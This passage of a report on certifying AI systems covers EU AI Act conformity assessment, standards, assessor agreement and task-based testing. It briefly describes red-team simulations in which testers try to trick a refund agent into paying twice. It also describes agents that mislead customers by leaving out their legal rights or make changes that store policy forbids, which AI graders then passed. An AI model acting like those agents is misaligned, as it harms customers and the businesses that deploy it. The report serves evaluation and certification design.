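| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Only if chosen | Only with a notified body |
| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body | Yes | Surveillance, including further tests |
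| Regulated products | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of the AI Act's | Usually | Surveillance, where an outside body assesses the product |

Under internal control, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms. Software for ranking job applicants can therefore carry a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, without an independent examination, though an employer who buys it may assume there was one. The provider must still monitor the system after sale, but the procedure includes no later visit to check that it does.

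A notified body is an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. It examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and it can test the AI system. It also returns to check that the provider is following its own procedures. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to combining a product certificate with a management-system certificate.

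The assessor's accreditation can help a reader tell the two kinds of certificate apart. ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for those that certify management systems. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends that notified bodies for stand-alone AI systems meet ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not establish that an assessor is competent to examine a technical system.

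A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. The certificate or declaration for the earlier version is not evidence that the modified system conforms, even if the provider sells both under the same name.

### Harmonised standards

The Act mostly sets out the results and processes required of providers, without specifying how engineers should implement them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains how standards are supposed to supply this detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that turns certain legal requirements into specific tasks and checks. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping.

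Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, but the provider still has to comply with the law. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a reader needs to know which standard a provider has followed and whether it is harmonised.

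So far, the available presumption of conformity concerns how providers run their organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, which covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI need. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. A provider that follows it can now claim the presumption for its quality management, but not for the accuracy, robustness or security of a particular system.

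Standards on those and related subjects are still being developed. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The standards catalogue iTeh listed January 2027 as the expected publication date for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, and May 2027 for the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. Once published, the standards will create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites them.

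The number of published documents is a poor measure of progress. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the responsible European committee and 35 under development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

There is also some dispute about how open the process is. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to address transparency in the work of the organisations that write these standards. This matters to anyone relying on a conformity assessment, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal advantage however much influence outsiders had on its contents.

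Even a complete set of standards would leave many pass marks undecided. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can require a robustness test but can't set one pass mark for every use, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose sector-specific standards that would refer to the general tests and add the pass marks. Without a sector standard, a reader has to find out who chose the pass mark and why.

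### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Providers do not yet have to complete these procedures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Its stated reasons include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

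A company that describes its high-risk system as "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 may have prepared thoroughly, but the main requirements for such systems are not yet binding. The buyer should ask whether the company means an internal review, an assessment by an outside body or only a plan, and which version of the system the claim covers.

Even after the new dates, some systems can be sold without an assessment under the Act. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling more units without additional certification under the Act, as long as the design stays unchanged. A hospital could therefore buy an AI medical device in 2029 that nobody has assessed against the Act, although medical device law would still apply. If the design changes significantly, the full requirements apply.

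Many AI systems change often, so most of them may soon lose this exemption. But it gives providers a reason to treat a change as insignificant. A buyer in 2029 should ask when a system was designed as well as when it was sold.

### Gaps in the procedures

Jacobs and colleagues argue that assessors should examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it, because nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. They argue that assessors should also return while the system is in use, because it is only possible to see over time whether the organisation follows its procedures.

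Under the original Act, some product laws let an assessor examine a device containing AI without assessing the provider's quality management system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added that assessment but deleted the provisions on technical documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, for some products, an assessor could then approve the provider without examining the AI system.

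The amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted largely resolves this objection by adding assessment and surveillance of the quality management system while keeping the provisions on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues wrote their article before this text was final, so their criticism of the proposal should not be applied to the law as it now stands.

Their criticism of internal control still applies, because the amendment didn't change the procedure for education, employment and most other listed uses. A provider of recruitment software will assess itself once, before sale, with no outside assessor. The procedure includes no surveillance of its quality system afterwards, though national authorities can investigate later.

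The Act also leaves a gap in how it classifies products. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess the device, and that law exempts most custom-made devices. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could cause death. It belongs to the highest risk class for medical devices, but no outside body has to assess it because it isn't implanted. The AI Act therefore doesn't classify it as high-risk, and none of the requirements for high-risk systems apply.

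The authors' employer accredits the organisations that would get more work if the law required more outside assessment, which is a reason to check their argument. But the gap follows from how the two laws fit together. Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that medical device law protects patients by other means. This may be enough for many custom-made products, though according to the AI Act itself, product laws may not address risks specific to AI.

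### An emotion-recognition system assessed by its developers

Legal assessments of high-risk systems are not yet available to study, but *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) shows what developers can learn from a smaller self-assessment, in this case of the software for an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records a viewer's face, the software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the installation's film changes accordingly.

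The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Assessors answer them using technical data and documentation, and argue from this evidence that the system meets each criterion. The catalogue covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

The researchers began by rebuilding the original software as closely as they could. It classified 54% of faces correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. But further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it was giving nearly equal probabilities to all four emotions, which the accuracy figure alone had not revealed. The training images also had no information on race, gender or age, so the researchers could not tell whether the software worked equally well for different groups.

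They then built a larger model, added more images and used other software to label the faces by demographic group. They also tested the model on altered images that simulated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. The two versions compared as follows, though the researchers measured their accuracy on different sets of images:

| | Rebuilt original | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Faces classified correctly | 54% | 68% |
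| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Fairness across groups | Not initially testable | Tested by gender, race and age |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version met the catalogue's requirements on reliability and fairness. The exercise was useful to them as developers because it made them look for problems that one overall figure had hidden, and they fixed several.

Anyone relying on the result would have to accept several of the developers' choices. The new version passed on accuracy because it exceeded a minimum of 60%, which would allow it to misread two faces in five. The software was right for only 46% of people over 70. The researchers could not find more training images for that group, and they accepted the weakness because older people are not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that it would have to be fixed before the software could be certified for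 other uses. A pass for this installation would therefore be poor evidence that the same software was suitable for a care home.

The rise in confidence is also ambiguous. Confidence is useful when it matches how often the software is right. If the 79% is an average over all answers, the new version is overconfident, because only 68% of its answers are correct. A developer could raise the confidence figure further without making any more answers correct.

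The study could not show that the whole system was trustworthy. The researchers examined only two of the catalogue's six areas and lacked time for others that they had also rated as medium risk. They judged their own work, and they tested the software on collections of images, not on visitors standing in front of the film.

The result also doesn't establish conformity with the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under the Act, so once the requirements apply, a provider that can't rely fully on harmonised standards or official common specifications will need a notified body. However well a system scores, the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes.

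### AIUC-1 for AI agents

The AI Act probably does not require anyone to assess the refund agent, so a voluntary certificate may be the only kind available. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is specifically for AI agents. It combines an audit of controls with adversarial simulations, in which testers try to make the agent do something harmful or forbidden, and it calls for new tests every quarter.

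That brings the assessment much closer to what the shop wants to know. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might check that the supplier has a procedure for preventing improper refunds. In a simulation, a tester can pose as a customer, claim that a parcel never arrived, and try to get two refunds of £150 on the same order. The result shows how the agent behaved in that conversation, though how much a run without failures proves depends on how many attempts the testers made and how they chose them.

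To interpret such a certificate, the shop would need to compare the tested agent with its own. The supplier may have tested a standard version that could look up orders but not issue refunds. It may also have used a different model, or instructions that the shop later rewrote. The shop should ask for the tested configuration, the types of attack, the number of attempts and the failures, including any the supplier says it has fixed.

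Quarterly tests are more frequent than a yearly management-system audit, but if the shop changes the underlying model the day after a test, the new model could go untested for almost three months. A change of model or tools should therefore trigger a new test right away.

AIUC also links certification to insurance, which gives the insurer a financial reason to care about failures. But AIUC both sets the standard and runs an insurance business, which creates conflicts of interest. A policy also covers only certain losses, up to a limit. It may reimburse the shop for fraudulent refunds without compensating a customer who gave up a valid claim because the agent misled them. The shop would need to check the exclusions before taking the policy as evidence that the insurer has priced the risk the shop cares about.

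In 2026 AIUC paired the standard with SOC 2, a common type of audit report on how a service company protects its systems and customer data. This can save a supplier from showing the same evidence to different auditors. But SOC 2 covers the company's controls, so a good result there doesn't make up for a weak result in the agent simulations.

### Why the management system still matters

An organisation's procedures still matter to safety. If a tester finds that the refund agent misleads the owner of the broken kettle in three out of 50 conversations, someone has to record the exact wording, the model and the instructions in use. Someone with the authority to change the agent has to take responsibility for the fault. After the change, the tester needs to repeat the conversations and check that the agent hasn't started refusing to discuss customers' rights altogether.

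An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check whether a supplier has arrangements for this. Bisconti and Galisai emphasise logs because people often discover AI incidents and near misses only by reviewing the records. For a system that acts through other software, they recommend recording each tool it used, the values it sent and the results it received. With such a log, the shop could tell whether the agent requested an excessive refund or the payment software wrongly approved one.

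They also recommend deciding in advance which changes require a new evaluation, since repeating every test after every update could be too expensive. A supplier might monitor refund totals continuously, run a fixed set of customer conversations each month, and order a full reassessment when it replaces the model. An auditor can examine the supplier's rule and the record of what happened after the last three updates.

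RIOT is a small example of why someone needs to be responsible for a system. In an earlier attempt, Autischer and colleagues found faults in the original software but could not correct them because nobody was actively developing it any more. They had to rebuild the software before they could use their findings to improve it.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers also publish a list of the functions they have tested and the interactions they have not yet tested, with a schedule for testing the rest. If the list showed that the supplier had tested refund limits but not advice about faulty goods, the shop could have the agent pass the kettle question to a member of staff.

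## Writing safety requirements that assessors can judge consistently

Anyone writing certification requirements has to decide how much judgement to leave to the assessor. If a requirement needs no judgement, every assessor will reach the same verdict, but it often covers only a small part of the harm it is meant to prevent.

Text alternatives for images show the trade-off, as with the airline logo described as a bird. Automated checkers still mostly can't tell whether the text is good, as Paxman points out in *Halt the fault in your alt* (2025). Requiring the text to help a blind visitor would address the real problem, but assessors would then have to work out what each image is for, and they might disagree.

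### What WCAG 2.0 left out

The W3C working group that wrote WCAG 2.0 tried to settle this by defining "testable". From 2003, a requirement was testable if an algorithm could decide with complete reliability whether it was met, or if the group believed that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion. The group didn't have to run an experiment to check this.

The group had good reasons for the rule. Developers had ignored some of WCAG 1.0's checkpoints because they were too vague, and W3C wanted governments to be able to write the new version into law. But in A List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*, Gian Sampson-Wild, a former member of the group, describes how the rule also led the group to drop WCAG 1.0's advice to use clear and simple language. The group removed this checkpoint in 2004 because evaluators couldn't test it reliably, although nobody thought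 it was bad advice. Its removal may partly explain why WCAG 2.0 covered so few of dyslexic users' problems.

Sampson-Wild also argued that experts would not agree about text alternatives. A website promoting migration to the Australian state of Victoria had a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants". Some people thought the image needed no text, others suggested "Guys chatting at work", and Sampson-Wild wanted a sentence about opportunities for business migrants. The working group replied that the draft had no criterion for quality because "the quality of the alt text can not be measured". The final standard does include some requirement for quality, since the text must serve an equivalent purpose.

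The 80% figure has little justification. WebAIM called it arbitrary, and a participant on a W3C mailing list recalled that the group later softened "8 of 10 testers" to something like "most testers". W3C's draft *Requirements for WCAG 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the needs of people with low vision or cognitive disabilities tend not to fit true-or-false criteria. It also calls for each requirement to have only one possible meaning, which will be hard to achieve while covering those needs.

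### How often accessibility experts agreed

In *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010) tested whether experts reached 80% agreement. They asked 22 accessibility experts and 27 students with 14 hours of training to judge pages from Facebook, IMDB, Bloomberg and Scientific American against all 61 WCAG 2.0 criteria. Evaluators marked each criterion "pass", "fail" or "not applicable".

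Even experts missed the target on about half of the criteria. Brajnik and colleagues found that 20% of the violations experts reported were false alarms, and that experts missed 32% of the true problems. For students, the figures were 42% and 49%. Some invited experts refused to take part because they considered certain criteria too subjective to judge.

A longer paper, *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012), reports results from 25 experienced evaluators on the same four pages. Only five of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on every page, and nine didn't reach it on any. On average, 73% of the evaluators gave the most common verdict, compared with 77% in the earlier paper. The overall error rate was around 29%. The two papers also used similar groups of people and may share much of their data, so the later result is not really independent confirmation.

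Brajnik and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if most experts gave it, so if most experts missed a problem, the few who spotted it counted as raising a false alarm. The error rates therefore measure how far one expert's audit is likely to differ from the consensus, but not how often the consensus is wrong about what disabled people can use.

In the 2012 paper, the students agreed with each other as much as the experienced evaluators did, but more of their verdicts were wrong. Checking only whether a scheme's assessors agreed would not have revealed this difference in accuracy.

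*Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016) suggests some reasons why assessors disagree. In the study, 20 students judged web pages alone and then in pairs. Some weren't sure whether the rule on moving content applied to banner advertisements. On the rule that menus must be consistent, some looked only at the page in front of them, while others checked neighbouring pages. Different browsers highlighted the selected item differently, and a few students overlooked a small form for entering an email address. The standard could resolve the first three problems by stating what the rule covers, which pages to check and which browser to use, but better wording wouldn't help students who didn't see the form.

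Text alternatives were among the criteria these students judged most accurately. That seems to contradict Sampson-Wild, but the students judged whole pages. A busy page may well contain at least one image with no description at all, so it fails the criterion without anyone having to decide whether the other descriptions are good.

A second assessor helps, especially if the two work separately. In the 2012 paper, the best arrangement combined the findings of two experienced evaluators and captured at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false alarms. When the students in the 2016 study discussed their findings in pairs, they missed 35% of the problems. In the earlier experiment, pairs of novices missed only 22% when the researchers added their separate findings together. These were different students, but the comparison suggests that discussion leads people to drop some correct findings.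 Assessors should therefore record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

Even low error rates matter when a certificate requires a pass on every criterion. WCAG 2.0 has 38 criteria at levels A and AA. Suppose a page meets all of them, and an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If those mistakes are independent, the page will pass all 38 only 46% of the time (0.98^38).

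### How to measure agreement

Brajnik and colleagues mostly report the share of assessors who gave the most common verdict, which makes assessors look somewhat more consistent than they are. If eight out of ten assessors pass a page and two fail it, this measure gives 80% agreement. But only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of assessors agree, or 64%. Pairwise agreement matters more to a shop that hires one assessor this year and another next year.

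Both measures become misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose that two assessors each read the same 100 conversations with the refund agent, and each fails five of them:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor passes** | 90 | 5 |
| **First assessor fails** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose two assessors review the same 100 conversations and each fails five, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the conversations but on none of the failures. If each had picked five conversations at random, they would have agreed slightly more often, on 90.5% on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

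Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the assessors had agreed on four of the five failures, raw agreement would have risen from 90% to 98%, and kappa from −0.05 to 0.79. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two assessors.

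The problem is common in safety tests because most replies are acceptable. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge whether replies were safe, then checked whether each model gave the same verdict on translations of those replies. On replies about regulated advice and automated decisions, one model repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Another gave the same verdict on every reply, so its raw agreement was 100% and alpha could not be calculated. The models were generally more reliable on overt harms such as violence.

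When failures are rare, kappa depends on a handful of cases and can be low even though the assessors rarely differ. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians had a kappa of 0.47, which the paper attributes partly to most verdicts falling in one category. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, was slightly higher at 0.50.

A scheme should therefore publish the whole table, including how many failures each assessor found and how many they had in common. It should also measure agreement on a sample with plenty of bad replies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It gives full credit to human-graded tests only if the developer reports a suitable agreement statistic or explains why none applies. A certification scheme could easily apply the same rule.

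### How far AI graders agree about written rules

Few certification bodies can afford to have people read thousands of conversations. Developers and researchers often use AI graders instead, which are language models that read a reply and decide whether it follows a rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently such graders apply OpenAI's model specification, a public document on how the company's models should behave.

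The researchers generated requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They collected replies from five OpenAI models and had three models from different companies grade the replies against the full specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the 5,000 replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, usually described as moderate agreement. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

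Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the specification rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The refund agent's reply about the broken kettle raises the same question of whether an accurate statement can break a rule by leaving something out. Unless the standard answers that question, each assessor will have to decide it individually.

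Another fault in the specification was that it gave graders no basis for preferring more helpful refusals. All the models refused to help someone who wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, and all the replies passed, although some suggested safer ways for the person to protect themselves and others offered nothing.

Disagreement can at least help authors find unclear rules. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 9.7% of the requests where their replies differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Many of the failures reflected conflicts or ambiguities in the specification. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) similarly treats a rule as ambiguous to the extent that people would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. Someone drafting a requirement will learn more from trying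 it on 30 awkward cases than from rereading it.

Graders seem to agree more when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), graders checked each reply for one specified violation. The AI grader's kappa with people was 0.71, nearly as high as the 0.76 between people. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests shopping agents on ambiguous store policies, asked for a score from 1 to 5 on how well the policy supported the conversation. The AI grader matched the score people had agreed on in 36% of cases and came within one point in 88%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a five-point scale leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no question.

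### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with airline and retail agents and recorded every change the agents made to the database. When an AI grader judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of conversations.

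Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The AI grader passed at least 10 of these 11, even when it had the policy document. A stronger model passed six without the document. With it, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

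A simple program did better, catching all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The program relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a real shop doesn't have. But a program can check the refund limit without an answer key by adding up the payments, so there is no reason to ask a language model to judge that from the conversation.

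Clearer wording can also make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the grading instructions that five AI graders disagreed about most. On a set of news summaries, this raised alpha, which measures agreement among the graders, by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) adds that an AI grader can match a human's verdict even when the written criteria conflict and don't establish which takes priority. The grader and the human may share a preference, and an assessor with different preferences could reach the opposite verdict from the same criteria.

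Researchers call the missing quality construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, and tests of alignment often targeted contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, because on the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement reached a kappa of only 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

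Bean and colleagues recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, stating what the definition excludes, and measuring its parts separately. A single "honesty" score for the refund agent could combine false statements about delivery dates, omissions about legal rights and invented discounts. A shop could not tell from that score which of these problems the agent had.

### Breaking the EU AI Act's duties into checks

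The AI Act states some duties in terms that assessors could interpret in many ways, such as "appropriate" accuracy. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to make the Act's duties checkable. They sort the duties into 11 groups, divide each group into smaller requirements, and assign methods to each requirement. A method is either a control, which concerns safeguards and documentation, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. They also label each method by whether it applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

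This helps an assessor see which part of the law each check belongs to and what kind of evidence it needs. But only 13 of the 66 methods are tests, and for several of those the assessor checks whether somebody else has done a test. For example, the assessor checks whether red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, took place. Two assessors would probably agree about that, even if all the attacks had succeeded.

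Buscemi and colleagues apply the framework to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. They report that the developers tested it with synthetic attacks, but give no number of attacks or required success rate. One of their methods requires that a human can take control at any time during operation. In the corresponding entry for the vehicle software, they state that engineers and operators can override its decisions during development, which is a weaker claim. They present the framework as a starting point, and it would need pass marks before two assessors could be expected to reach the same verdict on safety.

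The list also includes a check that the system explains technical terms in plain language. WCAG 2.0 dropped a similar checkpoint because evaluators were not expected to agree about it. Keeping the check is defensible, but whoever uses it should measure whether assessors agree.

### Writing the refund agent's requirements

To turn each of the shop's two wishes into a requirement, an author has to specify the harm, the situation, the forbidden act, the evidence and the pass mark. A reasonable first draft might look like this:

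| | Refund limit | Customers' rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | The shop loses money through excessive refunds | A customer gives up a valid claim for faulty goods |
| **Situation** | Any order, counting every conversation about it | A customer in a listed country reports a fault within the legal period |
| **Forbidden act** | Refunds and store credit on one order exceed £200 | The agent denies the legal remedy, or answers without mentioning it |
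| **Evidence** | Payment and store-credit records | Full conversations, read separately by two assessors with a lawyer's answer key |
| **Pass mark** | No breaches | No denials, and omissions in at most 1% of conversations |

Every row leaves something out, because choosing one harm excludes others. A fraudster who gets £190 back on each of ten orders costs the shop £1,900 without breaking the limit. The requirement on rights doesn't cover cases where the agent misleads customers in their favour, for example by promising a refund the shop doesn't owe.

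The definition of the situation matters little for the refund limit, though a customer could still avoid the limit by splitting a purchase into two orders. In the requirement on rights, the definition excludes late deliveries, cancelled orders and every country not on the list. It may also miss a customer who never mentions a fault and only asks, "Can I still send my kettle back?" An author could require the agent to ask why the customer wants to return the item, but that would be another requirement to test.

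The draft settles the kettle case by forbidding replies that omit the legal remedy, rather than replies that "mislead". Assessors can agree on whether a reply mentions the remedy much more easily than on whether it is misleading. But an agent could pass by mentioning the remedy in the last line of a long reply that few customers finish. The draft treats any answer without the remedy as a breach so that an agent can't pass by refusing to discuss the law. The author could make an exception for an agent that transfers the customer to a member of staff who can help.

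Whoever writes the refund limit must decide whether an attempt to exceed it counts as a breach. If the agent requests £300 and the payment software blocks the payment, the shop has lost nothing, and there is no breach under the draft requirement. The request is still a warning that the agent would overpay if the software failed, so the assessor should report attempts separately.

Payment records are good evidence if they are complete, but they won't show a free replacement that the agent arranged through the warehouse. Conversations are weaker evidence about rights, because they show what the agent wrote but not what the customer understood.

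Zero violations is a suitable pass mark for the refund limit because software can enforce it. For the requirement to tell customers their rights, someone has to choose a tolerable failure rate. If the shop has 10,000 such conversations a year, a 1% limit allows 100 customers to go without the information, and all of them could be people writing in their second language. The author should set separate limits for such groups and state who chose the numbers. Assessors can use statistics to work out how many conversations they need to read. The draft also needs a rule for cases where assessors disagree, and counting these as failures gives the supplier a reason to make the agent's replies clearer.

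The scheme owner should test the requirement before publishing it. Ten assessors could independently judge the same 60 conversations, of which perhaps 20 contain breaches, some obvious and some subtle. The owner would check which breaches they all caught, ask those who disagreed for their reasons, and rewrite the requirement where its wording caused the disagreement. A second trial should use new conversations, since the revised wording might fit only the old ones. The owner should also compare the verdicts with a consumer lawyer's, because the assessors could all be making the same mistake.

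Assessors may still disagree, for instance about whether the agent has put the remedy too far down in a reply. The owner could then report each assessor's score without a pass mark, or drop the requirement and state on the certificate that nobody assessed whether customers understood their rights. Either would be better than requiring a link to the returns policy instead, even though assessors would always agree on whether a reply included the link.

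## Testing with real tasks, affected people and adversaries

Assessors need test conversations to judge what the refund agent tells customers. An assessor could write the customers' messages or have another AI model play the customer. The scheme could also recruit people who resemble the shop's customers, or hire specialists to attack the agent. These methods find different faults, so the choice of method affects what a pass means.

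### Choosing people, tasks and a severity scale

In task-based testing, people try to get something done with a product while a tester records whether they manage it, as the Disability Rights Commission's panel did in 2004. Its main advantage over a checklist is that nobody has to predict the problem. That advantage didn't disappear with newer guidelines. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaskAudit*, cite a study by Mateus and colleagues in which users met 36 types of accessibility problem, of which WCAG 2.1 covered 22. (This counts types of problem, not how often each occurred, so it isn't comparable with the coverage figures for WCAG 2.0.)

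The choice of participants limits what a test can find. In *Automated Detection of Web Application Navigation Barriers for Screen Reader Users*, Jain, Huq and colleagues watched five blind people use Agoda, a travel site new to all of them. Each person thought aloud for half an hour while searching for a hotel in Sydney, then one in Tokyo, then a flight between the two. The second hotel search showed how people navigated once they knew the page. But the researchers recruited through a forum for visually impaired programmers and software users, and all five participants had used screen readers for at least ten years. Someone who had recently lost their sight would probably have had different problems.

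The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a tester can raise the success rate by choosing easy ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Lost in Simulation*, where people tried an online shop's AI agent. The researchers took 18 tasks from six difficulty levels and gave each person two harder and two easier ones in random order. Most groups had about 40 people, and each session took 35 to 40 minutes.

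*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessment can neglect the harms that affect people most. A shop can reduce that risk by basing test tasks on its complaints and refund disputes. But complaints miss some harms, because a customer who never realises that the AI agent misled them has no reason to complain.

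Testers also need to separate serious failures from annoyances. W3C (2026) proposes four severity tags in its September draft of WCAG 3.0, the planned successor to WCAG 2. "Physical harm" covers failures that can injure someone immediately, and "risk" covers those that unreasonably increase financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk. A "barrier" can stop someone from proceeding. "Friction" hinders them and may stop them if it accumulates. The working group is also considering how to adjust severity for context, since a missing text alternative matters more on a button than on an incidental picture.

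On this scale, having to ask the refund agent the same question three times counts as friction. The kettle reply counts as risk, even though the conversation went smoothly and the customer may have left satisfied.

### Software that uses a screen reader

A11yNavigator, a tool that Jain and colleagues built in 2025, tests websites by operating them through NVDA, a widely used screen reader, whereas ordinary accessibility checkers only examine a page's code. It first lists every control that a mouse user could click. It then moves through the page in three ways: with the Tab key, with shortcut keys that jump between buttons or links, and line by line with the down arrow. It flags any control that it can't reach. It also presses Enter or Space on each control and flags those where NVDA registers no change.

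A11yNavigator flagged 207 issues on 26 popular websites, and human evaluators confirmed 193 of them (93%). Some were serious. On the Indian railways' booking site, a blind passenger could reach the menus for ticket quota and travel class but couldn't open them. A11yNavigator also found 20 confirmed issues on the desktop page of NIH, the US medical research agency, where WAVE, a standard accessibility checker, reported no errors.

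The 193 issues include repeats, because one control could be counted again for each navigation method and screen size. Most issues also slowed users down more than they blocked them. Only seven involved controls that the down arrow missed, so users could nearly always reach a control by going through the page line by line. That took a median of about 100 key presses, compared with 29 using shortcut keys. In another 15 issues, users could reach a control but not operate it.

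Jain and colleagues also report that the tool detected 98.97% of the issues, which is probably too high. They searched for missed issues on only six sites, where they found two. But the percentage matches 193 detected issues out of 195, and those 193 include detections from the 20 sites where they didn't search for missed issues.

TaskAudit, which Zhong and colleagues built for Android apps, comes closer to doing what a user would do. One AI model lists tasks from a screenshot, such as opening a menu. Another tries to carry out each task through TalkBack, Android's screen reader, without seeing the screen. A final step checks the record to determine whether the app or the second model caused a failure.

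The researchers checked 475 interactions on 54 app screens by hand and found 78 accessibility errors. TaskAudit detected 48 of them and raised 23 false alarms. Three other automated tools detected between 4 and 20, and the one that detected 20 raised 118 false alarms. TaskAudit found, for example, a search tab labelled "explore" and a menu that opened on screen without any spoken announcement.

In 21 of the 30 cases that TaskAudit missed, it never generated a task that would have revealed the error. Any test based on tasks has this weakness, because a list of tasks can have gaps just as a list of requirements can. In another three cases, the agent got around the error in a way that a real user might not have found.

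Both tools use few resources. A11yNavigator needs nearly four hours of computer time per site, and TaskAudit takes about 19 minutes and costs $0.61 per screen. But they mostly help find violations of existing rules. Zhong and colleagues match all five of their error categories to WCAG criteria. Neither tool would have detected that people were looking for the minister's name in the wrong part of the Department of Health's website.

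### User testing in the WCAG 3.0 draft

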